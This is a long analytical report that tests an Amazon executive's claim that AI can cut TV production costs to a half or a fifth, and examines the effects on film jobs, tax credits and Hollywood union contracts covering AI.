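Albert Cheng estimates that AI can bring a show down to half of its usual cost, or even to almost a fifth. He was responding to Masunaga, who asked in the June 2026 interview how far AI could reduce a production budget. His published answer is a single sentence and includes no budget, named show or explanation of how he got the numbers.

An episode that used to cost $10 million would cost $5 million at half the price and $2 million at a fifth, so Amazon could make either two episodes or five for the same money. The lower figure matches what Cheng said in March about making five films for the price of one. Masunaga added the "or" between the two figures in square brackets, and it's unclear whether Cheng meant two kinds of show or what AI can do now and what it might do later.

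### What the money pays for

Studios rarely publish a series budget, and Amazon doesn't appear to have published one for any show made with AI. American budgets normally separate "above-the-line" costs, which cover the writers, producers, director and main cast, from "below-the-line" costs, which cover nearly everything else.

McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 people in the industry, roughly ranks the stages of production. Building sets, filming and reshooting make up most of the activity. Post-production can come second, particularly on science fiction and blockbusters with a lot of visual effects.

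To test Cheng's estimate, imagine an effects-heavy drama that costs $10 million per episode. These shares are purely illustrative:

| Cost | Share of the budget |
| --- | --- |
| Writers, producers, director and cast | 25% |
| VFX | 25% |
| Crew | 20% |
| Sets, costumes and props | 10% |
| Locations, travel and equipment | 10% |
| Editing, sound and music | 5% |
| Insurance, legal work and a reserve for overruns | 5% |

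The real shares vary a lot. A courtroom drama might spend almost nothing on VFX, while a series with a famous lead might spend far more than 25% above the line.

### What would have to get cheaper

Suppose AI makes a share s of the budget k times cheaper. The new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is:

1 − s + s/k

The first part, 1 − s, is the spending that AI doesn't affect. The second, s/k, is the reduced cost of the rest. If VFX are 25% of the budget and become five times cheaper, the new cost is 0.75 + 0.05, or 80% of the old one. That saves only 20% of the total, and even free VFX would save only 25%. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program gets when they speed up one part of it.

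To save more, AI has to affect more of the budget. Here is what happens to the imagined episode as more and more of its costs become five times cheaper:

| What becomes five times cheaper | Share of the budget | New cost of the episode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VFX | 25% | $8.0 million |
| Also sets, costumes and props | 35% | $7.2 million |
| Also locations, travel and equipment | 45% | $6.4 million |
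| Also crew | 65% | $4.8 million |
| Everything | 100% | $2.0 million |

The crew has to cost 80% less before the episode costs half as much as it did. In general, to halve a budget, AI has to lower costs in at least half of it, and half is enough only if that part becomes free. If AI cuts the cost of the affected part by 80%, that part has to make up 62.5% of the budget. If AI cuts the cost by 50%, it has to do so across the whole budget.

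Cutting the cost to a fifth is much harder, because it requires savings on at least 80% of the budget. In this example, the writers, producers, director and cast cost $2.5 million, which is more than a fifth of the $10 million budget, so Amazon would miss the target even if everything else were free. Since Cheng insists that these people will stay, a live-action show could cost a fifth as much only if they earned much less or if their share of the budget was small to begin with.

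Animation is a better candidate. An animated series has no locations or physical sets, and a large part of its budget goes to people who design, draw, model and animate. If AI affected 70% of the budget and cut that part to a fifth of its cost, the series would cost 44% of the original amount. All three series that Amazon ordered from its beta testers were animated, so Cheng may have had animation in mind when he gave the estimate. But the total still couldn't fall to a fifth of the original cost unless AI affected at least 80% of the budget.

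AI can also reduce the cost of a crew by shortening filming, without doing any crew member's job. Crews, stages and rented cameras cost money every day, so finishing sooner saves on all of them. A crew of 100 shot three episodes of *The Old Stories: Moses* in a week, according to the Miami Herald. That is 100 person-weeks on set, while a six-week shoot with the same crew would take 600. Some of the saving is lost because the production has to pay AI artists to work on the stage and do more of its planning beforehand.

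Travel is another cost outside VFX that AI could plausibly reduce. Cheng told Masunaga that AI productions can use a soundstage and "don't need to go to London". A former film executive told McKinsey that where a studio might once have closed parts of a city for two months to film a car chase, it could now recreate the streets virtually. Jon Erwin filmed *Moses* with cardboard columns on the same lot where, in 1926, Cecil B. DeMille hired hundreds of workers to build Jerusalem. If the imagined episode could save on sets and locations as well as effects, its cost could fall from $10 million to $6.4 million.

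The executives who spoke to McKinsey were much less optimistic than Cheng. They saw potential productivity gains of 5% to 10% in particular uses. A 10% gain would cut the cost of the same work by about 9%. If that applied to all the VFX in the imagined episode, the episode's total cost would fall by about 2%. AI tools have improved so quickly that these estimates may already be out of date.

McKinsey also estimates that AI could influence about 20% of American spending on original content within five years. Even if everything in that 20% became free, that spending would fall by only a fifth, so AI is unlikely to halve the cost of television in general any time soon. A few shows could still be very cheap, because the 20% is an average that includes shows with hardly any AI.

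### House of David and the $15 million episode

*House of David* is Amazon's closest thing to a real example. Jeff Thomas, who makes films with generative AI and directed two of the season 2 episodes, said each cost less than $5 million, according to the Miami Herald. Studios had thought the show would need a *Game of Thrones*-scale budget of $12 million to $15 million per episode. Thomas's figure is at most 42% of the lower estimate and 33% of the higher one, so on paper it falls within Cheng's range.

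Erwin hasn't disclosed the budget, so Thomas's figure can't be checked against it. The figure is believable, though, because the makers have said all along that they had little money.

The bigger problem is that the $12 million to $15 million is an estimate for a show nobody made, with enormous battles filmed conventionally, which Erwin says he could never have afforded. If he had instead made a smaller version without AI, with two modest battles, for $6 million per episode, AI would have saved about $1 million, or 17%. The rest of the supposed saving would be the cost of larger battles that he wouldn't have filmed without AI.

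Viewers got bigger armies, which is worth something, but the improvement is in what $5 million can buy. Amazon doesn't have an extra $10 million to spend on another series, because it never had that money to save. Erwin more or less concedes this about *Moses* when he says the right comparison is with not making it at all.

It is also doubtful that AI accounts for the whole gap. If AI made the costs it affected five times cheaper, it would have had to affect 73% of the budget to reduce it from $12 million to $5 million, or 83% to reduce it from $15 million to $5 million. The season had at most 400 shots with generative AI, while a season of drama normally has thousands of shots. The AI shots would probably have been among the most expensive to make conventionally, so their share of the budget would have been larger than their share of the shots, but they seem unlikely to have made up three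 quarters of it.

A show can be cheap for many reasons other than AI, such as a less famous cast, a fast shoot or costumes left over from the previous season. Masunaga mentions the horror film *Obsession*, a box-office hit with a production budget of less than $1 million, but does not credit AI for its low budget. Horror filmmakers have long kept costs down by using a few actors and one or two locations.

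Comparing the two seasons of *House of David* would be more useful. They had the same makers and story, but season 2 had about five times as many AI shots. If season 2 cost much less per episode, with battles of similar size, AI would be a good explanation. The test would be imperfect because the production also moved some filming from Greece to Los Angeles. Erwin would have to release both budgets to make the comparison possible.

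He has also claimed that filmmakers can now do "those things" up to five times faster and for less than 30% of the cost. It isn't clear what "those things" are. If he meant a whole production, he was claiming a saving of more than 70%, which is more than Thomas's numbers necessarily imply. If he meant only the VFX, and they make up 25% of the budget, the total cost would fall by more than 17.5%. The second reading is much easier to believe.

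### Netflix's half-price footage

Netflix has given the clearest cost figure from outside Amazon. On an earnings call on July 16, 2026, its co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that the documentary series *The American Experiment* contained 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", which Netflix had made "twice as fast and at half the cost" (Gerut, 2026, *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*). The comparison was with "other available methods" (Lang, 2026, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*).

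Sarandos's figure of half the cost applies to 17 minutes of footage, while Cheng's estimate, which has a similar upper end, is for a whole show. *The American Experiment* has five episodes. If each lasts an hour, the AI footage is about 6% of the series. If that footage would otherwise have taken 6% of the budget, making it at half the cost saves 3% of the budget. Historical battles cost far more per minute than interviews, so the footage would probably have taken a larger share. At 25% of the budget, the saving would be 12.5%.

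Even that may be too generous, because Sarandos added that in many cases the productions couldn't have afforded the key shots and would have left them out. If a battle costs $2 million by conventional methods and $1 million with AI, a producer who had planned to film it conventionally saves $1 million. But one who had planned to have a historian describe the battle can also truthfully claim to have made it at half the cost, despite having to spend an extra $1 million or take it from something else.

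Netflix's letter to shareholders that day, *FINAL Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), is less specific. It puts the number of titles made with generative AI in 2026 at roughly 300, with most of the work in post-production, and describes the results as faster and cheaper than traditional methods, but it gives no figure for the saving. The number of titles is good evidence that producers find the tools useful, but weak evidence about budgets, because a title might count if AI cleaned up a single crowd scene.

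Lang recalls a more dramatic claim from 2025, when Sarandos said AI helped finish a VFX sequence in the Argentine series *The Eternaut* ten times faster than usual. Like Erwin's two weeks for the Goliath scene, this figure measures time, and it doesn't mean the sequence was ten times cheaper. It also covers only one sequence, which Netflix presumably chose because it went well. The figure of twice as fast for 17 minutes of footage is probably closer to what a production can expect.

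Savings from AI may not reduce a company's total spending. Netflix's spending on content rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026, according to Gerut. Live programmes are part of the reason. Sarandos also expects Netflix to spend what it saves through AI on more content, and Cheng says Amazon will do the same.

Amazon's totals are also hard to interpret. In November, Amazon (2026) said it had doubled its investment in cast and crew since buying the film studio MGM in 2022. It also expanded film production over those years, so the increase doesn't show whether each film got cheaper or more expensive. AI Studio also didn't exist for most of that period.

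Cheaper images have led to bigger budgets before. McKinsey cites Bryn Mooser, a cofounder of the studio Asteria, as saying that the computer-generated dinosaurs in *Jurassic Park* changed the industry and ultimately made films more expensive. Once audiences had seen them, other studios wanted effects as good. If AI lets every series show an army of 100,000, a rival may decide to spend more on its own.

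### What the estimates leave out

The calculation depends heavily on k, the number of times cheaper AI makes a piece of work, and it is easy to get a high k by leaving out costs. Neither Cheng nor Sarandos specified what he had included. For a single shot, a fuller count would be:

cost of a finished shot = n(c + r) + f

Here n is the number of attempts, c the computing charge for each attempt, r the cost of having somebody check it, and f the cost of cleaning up the version they choose.

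Suppose a conventional VFX shot costs $5,000. With AI, an artist generates 25 clips at $7 each and spends five minutes on each one, which adds $5 per clip at a wage of $60 an hour. The total is $300, which is almost 17 times cheaper. If the chosen clip then needs three days of repairs at $600 a day, the shot costs $2,100 and AI is only 2.4 times cheaper. If repairs raised the cost of all the VFX in the imagined episode by the same proportion, the saving on the whole budget would fall from 23.5% to 14.5%.

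All these amounts are illustrative, but clean-up could easily be the largest of them. The makers of *Flicker* spent more and more of their time on it as deadlines approached. A production made for phones can skip most of the repairs needed for 4K on a large television.

The computing cost of generating clips is probably a small part of a series budget. The Kalshi advertisement cost less than $2,000 and took at least 300 clips, so each clip cost less than $7. At that price, a season with 400 AI shots and 25 attempts per shot would need 10,000 clips, costing under $70,000. Longer or sharper clips would cost more, but even at five times the price the total would be under $350,000. Checking each clip for five minutes would take one person about 21 working weeks.

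Agents are harder to budget for because nobody knows in advance how many steps one will take or how often it will retry. Amazon has had this trouble in its general AI work, where internal figures show projects running far over budget, according to *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026). One job that used Claude, Anthropic's language model, cost $1.8 million, went 860% over budget and failed. That implies a planned cost of less than $190,000.

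The job wasn't a film production, so its cost is a poor guide to what one normally costs. But it shows that a company with plenty of AI experience can misjudge a computing bill by a factor of almost ten. *AWS re:Invent* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in December 2026 that unpredictable bills were holding back the use of autonomous agents. Project Nara relies on agents to carry information between tasks, so its productions could have the same problem.

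Amazon's studio rents its computing from AWS, another part of the same company. If AWS charges the studio a low internal price, a show can cost Amazon much more than the studio's books record. An outside producer would have to pay the market price, which could change. McKinsey considers it unclear how much of the savings the AI suppliers will keep. If they compete as hard as the makers of language models do, their tools could become cheap, but if a few models become much better than the rest, their makers could charge more.

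Legal checks add work too. Lori McCreary, a producer, told McKinsey that she now has to ask whether AI helped write a script, so that she can document the human contribution and show that the work qualifies for copyright. Pictures and music need the same checks. Software can keep some of these records automatically, but producers will still want a lawyer to review the difficult cases.

The cost of the tools themselves doesn't appear in any one show's budget. In March 2026, Netflix bought InterPositive, the actor Ben Affleck's film technology company, for up to $600 million, according to Gerut. At the full price, Netflix would have to save $1 million on each of 600 titles to get its money back. Sarandos said in July that it was still "early days" for results from the purchase. Amazon hasn't disclosed what it spends on AI Studio's engineers and scientists, but spread over only a few shows,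 that spending could add a lot to the cost of each.

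## What happens to film and television jobs?

Halving the cost of the imagined $10 million episode required cutting its crew costs by 80%. A studio can't easily save that much on a crew without paying for less work. Cheng accepts that each crew will shrink but thinks total employment in film and television will grow.

Masunaga pointed out that crews used to be much larger than the 100 or so people Cheng had mentioned. Cheng replied that Amazon would make more productions, each in less time. He said jobs would turn over faster, so "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". He also expected new types of jobs, and said AI tools make experienced people more valuable.

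### More hirings with the same amount of work

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a production employs 250 people for 20 weeks, which makes 5,000 person-weeks of work. With AI, a similar production needs 100 people for 10 weeks, or 1,000 person-weeks. The total then depends on how many productions the studio makes with its old budget:

| | Productions | Hirings | Person-weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
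| Old method | 1 | 250 | 5,000 |
| AI, and the studio keeps the savings | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI halves the cost, and the studio makes two shows | 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| AI cuts the cost to a fifth, and the studio makes five shows | 5 | 500 | 5,000 |

With five shows, the number of hirings doubles. Cheng could truthfully say that AI had created twice as many jobs, but each would last half as long, so the total amount of work would stay the same. With two shows, both the number of hirings and the total amount of work fall.

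Shorter jobs are also worse for freelancers, who aren't paid between jobs. A freelancer who waits four weeks between jobs is paid for about 43 weeks a year if each job lasts 20 weeks, and about 37 if each lasts 10.

If the studio's budget stays the same and it spends all of it on productions, the general rule is:

new total work = old total work × L/C

L is the fraction of the labour that each show still needs, and C is the fraction of the cost that remains. In the two-show case, L is 0.2 and C is 0.5, so 40% of the work is left. Total work falls unless costs fall at least as far as labour does.

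That condition is hard to meet in live action, because the cast and writers cost as much as before and some of the money that used to pay wages now pays for computing. In the imagined episode, cutting the cost of crew, effects, sets and travel to a fifth still left a total of $4.8 million, close to the two-show case.

Cheng's argument works best for productions that nobody would otherwise have made. If Erwin is right that *The Old Stories: Moses* was one of them, all of its jobs were extra. But the shoot took only 100 person-weeks, so it would take 50 like it to provide as much work as the old production in the example.

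### Would Amazon make more shows?

Amazon's recent spending on films is a discouraging precedent. Amazon expects to have released 133 films between 2022 and 2026, 9% more than the 122 that Amazon and MGM together released in the previous five years. Production spending doubled over the same periods, from $2.6 billion to $5.22 billion, so average spending per film rose from about $21 million to $39 million.

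Inflation explains part of the increase, and the totals don't include television, where Cheng wants more shows. The extra money came from Amazon's budget, not from AI savings. Still, a studio with more to spend may well make bigger productions rather than more of them.

Streaming services may not want many more series either. American streaming companies made 260 series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles County analysis described in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). They evidently decided that making 539 a year wasn't worthwhile at 2022 costs. Cheaper production could change their minds, but viewers have no more time to watch series than they did in 2022.

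More productions also don't always mean more work. FilmLA (2026), the nonprofit that coordinates filming permits in the Los Angeles area, surveyed 17 studio operators about their sound stages. Between 2023 and 2024, projects rose by 5%, from 1,225 to 1,287, but shoot days fell by 8%, from 8,671 to 7,940. The average project shortened from 7.1 days to 6.2. AI probably had little to do with this, since scripted television, which tends to occupy a stage for a long time, fell by 23% while commercials and music videos increased.

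### Work in Los Angeles in 2025 and 2026

Hall reports that film and television companies in Los Angeles County had an average of 92,454 people on their payrolls in 2025, 36.3% below the 2022 peak and 21.3% below 2019. That implies a loss of nearly 53,000 jobs in three years. The figure is a fairly good test of Cheng's prediction because it is an average over the year, so it would rise only if there were more work. The average is the same whether 250 people work 20 weeks each or 500 people work 10 weeks each.

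FilmLA's figures are more recent but narrower, because they count shoot days. *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum* defines a shoot day as one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within 24 hours, so a crew of 10 counts the same as a crew of 250.

| Period | Shoot days on location | Change from a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of 2025 | 19,694 | −16.1% |
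| April to June 2026 | 4,711 | −12.7% |
| July to September 2026 | 4,171 | −4.8% |

The decline in on-location filming in Los Angeles slowed during 2026, but third-quarter filming was still far below its five-year average. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) puts the gap at nearly 29%, while *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026) puts it at 38.5%. Both articles used the same FilmLA data, so they must have calculated the average differently.

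Figures for a single quarter can also be misleading. In May, *Film industry and labor leaders celebrate* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, announced that feature film shoot days had risen by more than 52% in a year. In the next quarter, shoot days were 19.9% lower than a year earlier, according to FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026).

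The workers Bushman (2026) interviewed in September for *President Trump says ‘Hollywood is dead.’* used phrases such as "a dying industry" and "incredibly uncertain".

### How much of the decline is older than AI

Most of the fall in scripted production happened before studios could use video models for finished shots. Greater Los Angeles had 228 scripted projects in 2022 and 183 in 2023, according to FilmLA. TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024* reported 157 for 2024, which is 31% fewer than in 2022. OpenAI did not release Sora until December 2024, and the first season of *House of David* came out two months later.

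Writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, and production was also moving elsewhere. LAist, citing an Otis College study, reported that Los Angeles County's share of American film and television jobs fell from 35% to 27% that year, and that no single rival city gained most of the lost jobs.

Production of cinema films in Los Angeles fell by 52% between 2019 and 2025, and the county analysis attributes more than three quarters of the decline to lost market share. AI doesn't explain why a producer films in London instead of Los Angeles. That leaves at most about 13 of the 52 percentage points for all other causes, including AI.

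AI doesn't appear to have caused other recent losses either. Television filming on location fell by 617 days between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and reality shows accounted for 448 of those days. Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery has put about 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles at risk, mostly in corporate, technology and property roles, according to another report that Hall cites.

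Any effect of AI is more likely to appear in commercials. Their shoot days fell by 15.9% in the third quarter of 2026, and advertisers have been quick to adopt AI video, as with the cheap Kalshi advertisement. But advertisers also have a reason to film outside California, because commercials don't qualify for the state's film tax credit, and FilmLA doesn't separate the two causes.

None of this shows that AI has eliminated few jobs, because shoot days don't measure employment among people who work at a computer. If every effects company in Los Angeles laid off half its artists, the number of shoot days could stay the same.

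### Which jobs are most exposed

The work that AI has already done, or that Amazon is hiring people to do with it, gives a reasonable idea of whose jobs are at risk:

| Work | What AI has done or may do |
| --- | --- |
| Visual effects | Cut out moving objects in minutes instead of days; added thousands of soldiers to battles in *House of David* |
| Storyboards and concept art | AWS trained a model to draw storyboards in the style of *Picchu*; Amazon's job advertisement lists both uses |
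| Background acting | *Moses* had 20 extras on set and hundreds of generated ones |
| Building and painting sets | Software added the carvings to Pharaoh's cardboard columns and extended half-built sets |

The newsletter article *Amazon's Next Big Bet* argued that AI was already eliminating VFX jobs and pushing the remaining artists to learn the new tools. The article is commentary rather than a count of jobs, but the trend it describes is plausible. Concept artists may have been affected first, because AI could make convincing still pictures years before it could make convincing video.

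The effect on sound jobs is less clear. The makers of *House of David* used about 30 tools to produce pictures and sound, but some of those tools were traditional programs. Editors and sound designers were also already short of work in 2026 for other reasons.

AI can take over part of a job without eliminating it, but the number of jobs may still fall. If ten effects artists spend 40% of their time tracing outlines and AI takes over all the tracing, six artists can finish the same shots. For a season with 850 effects shots, the producers would have to raise the order to about 1,400 to keep all ten artists busy. That could happen, because studios often spend savings on better-looking effects, but only if the producers want the extra shots.

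New jobs are appearing too. Broadcast International reported that AI Studio was offering up to £135,000 a year for creative executives who know generative AI. These are senior posts, so an effects artist who loses work on a series is unlikely to get one.

### The loss of junior posts

Besides inbetweening, AI can take over other beginners' work, such as the outline tracing and wire removal that new effects artists often start with. After six months of this work, an artist notices when an edge flickers or a shadow falls the wrong way, and can later judge whether a generated shot is good enough. A company that gives all this work to AI may have trouble finding supervisors in ten years.

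Actors have a similar problem. *Amazon's Next Big Bet* warned that generated crowds could destroy a route into acting. Many actors work as extras, for low pay, while they look for bigger parts and make contacts. Union contracts restrict some uses of AI to replace performers, but they can't make a producer plan a scene with more extras.

Cheng's example of smaller crews is particularly bad for beginners. Suppose that every production in the earlier illustration needs 15 heads of department:

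| | Work for heads of department | Work for everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One old production | 300 person-weeks | 4,700 |
| Two AI productions | 300 | 1,700 |
| Five AI productions | 750 | 4,250 |

With two shows, department heads have as much work as before, and the entire loss of work falls on everyone else. With five, the department heads' work more than doubles, while everyone else still loses about 10% of theirs. Experience would then become more valuable, as Cheng says, but there would be fewer ways to get it.

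The five-show case could help people who have already started their careers. If all five shows film at once, they need 75 heads of department instead of the 15 the old production needed, so a good assistant could get promoted much sooner.

Individual productions have little reason to train beginners. Most film workers are freelancers, so a beginner whom a producer spends ten weeks teaching may work for a rival next. Each producer saves money by hiring only experienced people, but the industry later runs short of them. Apprenticeships with shared funding could help, and Los Angeles County has put about $6.24 million into training partnerships for creative workers.

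Amazon does hire beginners in other parts of its business. The 11,000 hires in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* include junior employees as well as interns. A company that uses AI can therefore still hire young people, but these jobs are at Amazon, not on film crews.

### Amazon's own layoffs

Amazon cut roughly 30,000 corporate jobs in two rounds, 14,000 in October 2025 and about 16,000 in January 2026. Together they were its largest layoff ever, according to Reuters. ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* lists Prime Video among the businesses affected by the January round.

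Amazon's executives gave different accounts of AI's role in the layoffs. In the October announcement, Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly", CIO Dive (2025) reported. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and attributed them to culture, according to *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

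In its January message to staff, Amazon again gave organisational reasons for the cuts, saying it was "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy" (Amazon, 2026). It has also said that it hired too many people during the pandemic. But Reuters reported in February that Amazon had cited AI's successes as one reason for the cuts.

These statements are at least partly compatible. AI could have made Amazon confident that it could manage with fewer people, even if AI hadn't taken over the particular jobs the company cut, which is close to what Galetti said. But Amazon hasn't published a breakdown by cause, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 30,000 jobs were cut because of AI, or how many were at Prime Video.

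Galetti also said that broad cuts every few months were "not our plan", but smaller ones continued. In July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence division, which builds its large AI models, but didn't say how many, according to Millward's *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (2026). The News International's *Amazon lays off employees in artificial general intelligence division* (2026) described these cuts as the latest in a series of smaller reductions since January. Amazon then cut retail jobs in October, according to Miller's *Amazon cuts retail jobs amid one of its biggest shopping days* (2026).

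The layoffs show that Amazon is willing to cut staff while it invests heavily in AI, which makes it harder to take Cheng's optimism on trust. But they are poor evidence about film crews, because most crew members work for one production at a time and aren't on Amazon's corporate payroll. If a series hires 100 people where it would once have hired 250, the lost jobs won't be announced as layoffs.

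### Should tax incentives cover AI-assisted filming?

California gives film and television producers tax credits, which reduce a company's tax bill, for productions made in the state. At AI on the Lot in May, Cheng asked the audience to campaign for "AI assisted tax incentives". He called AI a "model that can bring production back to L.A.", according to *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*.

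He told Masunaga that Amazon had been talking to "a number of bodies" about the idea, but he didn't know who would take it up. It is also unclear whether he wants the rules changed to allow credits for smaller productions, for money spent on AI tools, or for both.

The case for the proposal is strongest for Los Angeles crews. The first season of *House of David* filmed in Greece and employed local workers. Part of the second season moved to an LED stage in Los Angeles, which gave the city more work than before, even with a smaller crew. The county has 8.3 million square feet of stage space, and two new facilities opened in early 2026. But Greece loses the work, so the move doesn't support Cheng's claim about total employment.

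Smaller productions also seem to suit Los Angeles. Between 2022 and 2025, the county made 12.3% of the American wide releases that cost less than $20 million, up from 8.3% in the three years before, according to Hall. This was the only budget range in which its share rose. If AI moves more films into that range, the city could benefit.

There is good evidence that incentives affect where producers film. Productions with California credits had 505 shoot days in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier. CBS moved its drama *Tracker* from British Columbia, and its showrunner said the credit had made the move possible. However, film, comedy and drama shoots without credits fell by roughly a fifth over the same period. Some of the apparent gain may come from productions that would have filmed in Los Angeles anyway and now get a credit.

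The main objection is that states justify these credits by the jobs they support, and Cheng wants them for a method that needs fewer people. California's programme is limited to $750 million a year, so a credit for one production can leave less for another. Two small crews may deserve as much help as one large crew that does the same amount of work, but the same credit supports less employment if a production spends half as much on wages and twice as much on computing.

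The credit also brings in little more tax revenue than it costs. In an older estimate, the Los Angeles County Economic Development Corporation (LAEDC) calculated that each dollar of credit generated $8.60 in labour income and $1.07 in initial state and local tax revenue. If AI-assisted productions generated 7% less tax revenue per dollar of credit, state and local governments would no longer get their money back directly. That could easily happen if producers spent the money on computing in another state or on video models from a Chinese company such as Kling.

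A credit for AI tools would benefit Amazon twice, because its studio would receive the credit and AWS, which it owns, sells the computing. A production that costs a fifth as much because of AI also needs less public help than an ordinary one. But productions that use LED walls can film just as well in London, and both Britain and New York have doubled their studio space in five years and offer generous incentives. California might therefore have to subsidize even cheap productions to get them to film there.

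A tax credit could avoid some of these problems if it covered the wages of California residents but not computing. Five small productions would then together receive about as much as one large production with the same total wages. A bill that reached Governor Gavin Newsom's desk in September 2026 could benefit a threatened group of workers: editors, sound designers and others in post-production (Guzman-Lopez, 2026, *Hollywood editors are hurting. Can a new tax credit change things?*).

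## What do Hollywood's union contracts allow?

The most detailed limits on how studios may use AI come from their contracts with Hollywood's unions. These contracts allow most of what AI Studio's tools do. Actors have the strongest protection, because a studio generally needs an actor's consent to copy their face or voice. The contracts give much less protection to people whose work a studio no longer needs.

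### Who bargains for whom

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for Amazon and the other big studios. It bargains with each union separately.

| Union | Members | Current contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writers Guild of America (WGA), East and West | Writers | May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030 |
| SAG-AFTRA | Actors, stunt performers, extras | July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 |
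| Directors Guild of America (DGA) | Directors and their teams | July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 |
| IATSE | Camera, editing, costume and other crew | August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2027 |
| The Animation Guild, a branch of IATSE | Animation artists and many animation writers | August 1, 2024 to July 31, 2027 |

Members ratified all three of the 2026 contracts. Among actors the vote was 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported.

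A union contract binds only the companies that sign it. The list of companies in the writers' agreement (WGA, 2026) includes Amazon Studios LLC and two MGM companies. BuzzFeed, pocket.watch and Wonder Project aren't on it under those names. They may have signed separately or may use production companies with other names, so their series could still be covered. But an order from Amazon doesn't by itself mean that union terms apply to a show's writers.

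The new terms for actors and directors came too late for *The Old Stories: Moses*, which Jon Erwin filmed in March 2026, and for the shorts that Amazon's testers started that spring.

### Writers

Writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The deal that ended the strike, which DLA Piper (2023) dates to September 25, included these rules:

- A language model can't be a credited writer, and text it generates doesn't count as source material.
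- A studio must tell a writer if the material it hands over came from generative AI.
- Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it.

All of these protections continue under the 2026 contract, according to the WGA's summary.

The rule about source material is mainly about money. Suppose a studio has a language model outline the detective series and hires a writer to turn the outline into a script. If the outline counted as source material, the studio could treat the writer as adapting an existing work, which can mean a smaller credit and fewer rights in the story. Under the contract, the outline can't reduce the writer's credit.

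Credit also determines residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work. Under the 2026 contract, a writer with a "Teleplay by" credit gets the whole fixed residual if nobody has a "Story by" credit. The WGA says this raises the writer's residual by 44% to 54%, depending on the episode's length. The change could remove one small financial reason to have a model invent the story, though it isn't an AI rule.

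The disclosure rule is harder to enforce because a writer can't easily tell where an outline came from. A provenance record like the one Amazon promises in Project Nara could help settle a dispute if the union could obtain it.

The WGA can also ask each company for a meeting at least twice a year about the company's current and planned use of generative AI, so the union could question Amazon directly about Nara. These meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, so the union might not be free to tell the public what it learned.

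### Copies of real actors

SAG-AFTRA's rules depend on whether a generated figure copies a real person. A digital replica is a copy of a particular actor's voice or likeness. The union's 2023 contract distinguished replicas made with the actor's participation for a specific production, usually by scanning, from those made independently of any production.

SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* explains the basic procedure. A producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or give notice at the time of hiring if the actor is hired less than 48 hours before it. The actor has to sign the consent separately, and the producer has to give a "reasonably specific description" of how it will use the replica. For a series, the producer must identify each episode. A different use later needs new consent.

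The studio owns the replica but can't use it freely. The union compares the replica to film clips, which a studio also owns but often can't reuse without getting the actor's permission and paying again.

The contract's weak point is that it lets a producer refuse to hire anyone who won't agree to a scan. A star can negotiate, but an extra who refuses will probably lose the day's work. The union responds that producers already did this before 2023, but less openly.

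The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarizes the 2026 changes. The most important for AI Studio is probably the rule on replicas made without a scan. Reference pictures or fine-tuning can be enough to copy an actor, and the new contract clarifies that such a copy has the same protection as a scanned one.

It also narrows an exception for alterations. A producer can use a replica to change a performance without asking the actor again, as long as the change doesn't go beyond how the actor's work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". From now on, a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day of performing the scene. If the detective turns to the window in silence, the producer can't write him a line months later and use the new script to justify generating it. In a case like Ben Kingsley's younger face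 in *Moses*, the exception might cover the change if the actor's script already called for a younger man.

Several other changes are relevant to a platform like Nara:

- **Pay:** A producer that uses a replica it didn't create must pay at least the union's daily rate for an actor. It also owes residuals if a human performance of that kind would earn them. Previously the actor had to negotiate the price alone.
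- **Dubbing:** A producer will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language. This applies only to productions that start filming on or after July 1, 2027.
- **Security:** Only people with a legitimate business need may have access to a replica, so a production couldn't leave one open to everybody in a shared online workspace.
- **Sale:** A studio that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the contract's protections.
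- **Strikes:** A producer can't use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to work.

The dubbing rule could affect Amazon quite a lot, since its 2025 job advertisements for work on AI tools mentioned adapting films for other countries. But a film that starts shooting in June 2027 stays under the old rule, even if Amazon dubs it years later.

### Invented actors

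The contract uses the term "Synthetic" for a generated performer, such as Tilly Norwood, that isn't a copy of a real person. To qualify, the figure must give the clear impression of being a real performer and play a role for which the producer hasn't hired a human. It also can't resemble an identifiable actor or be voiced by a human.

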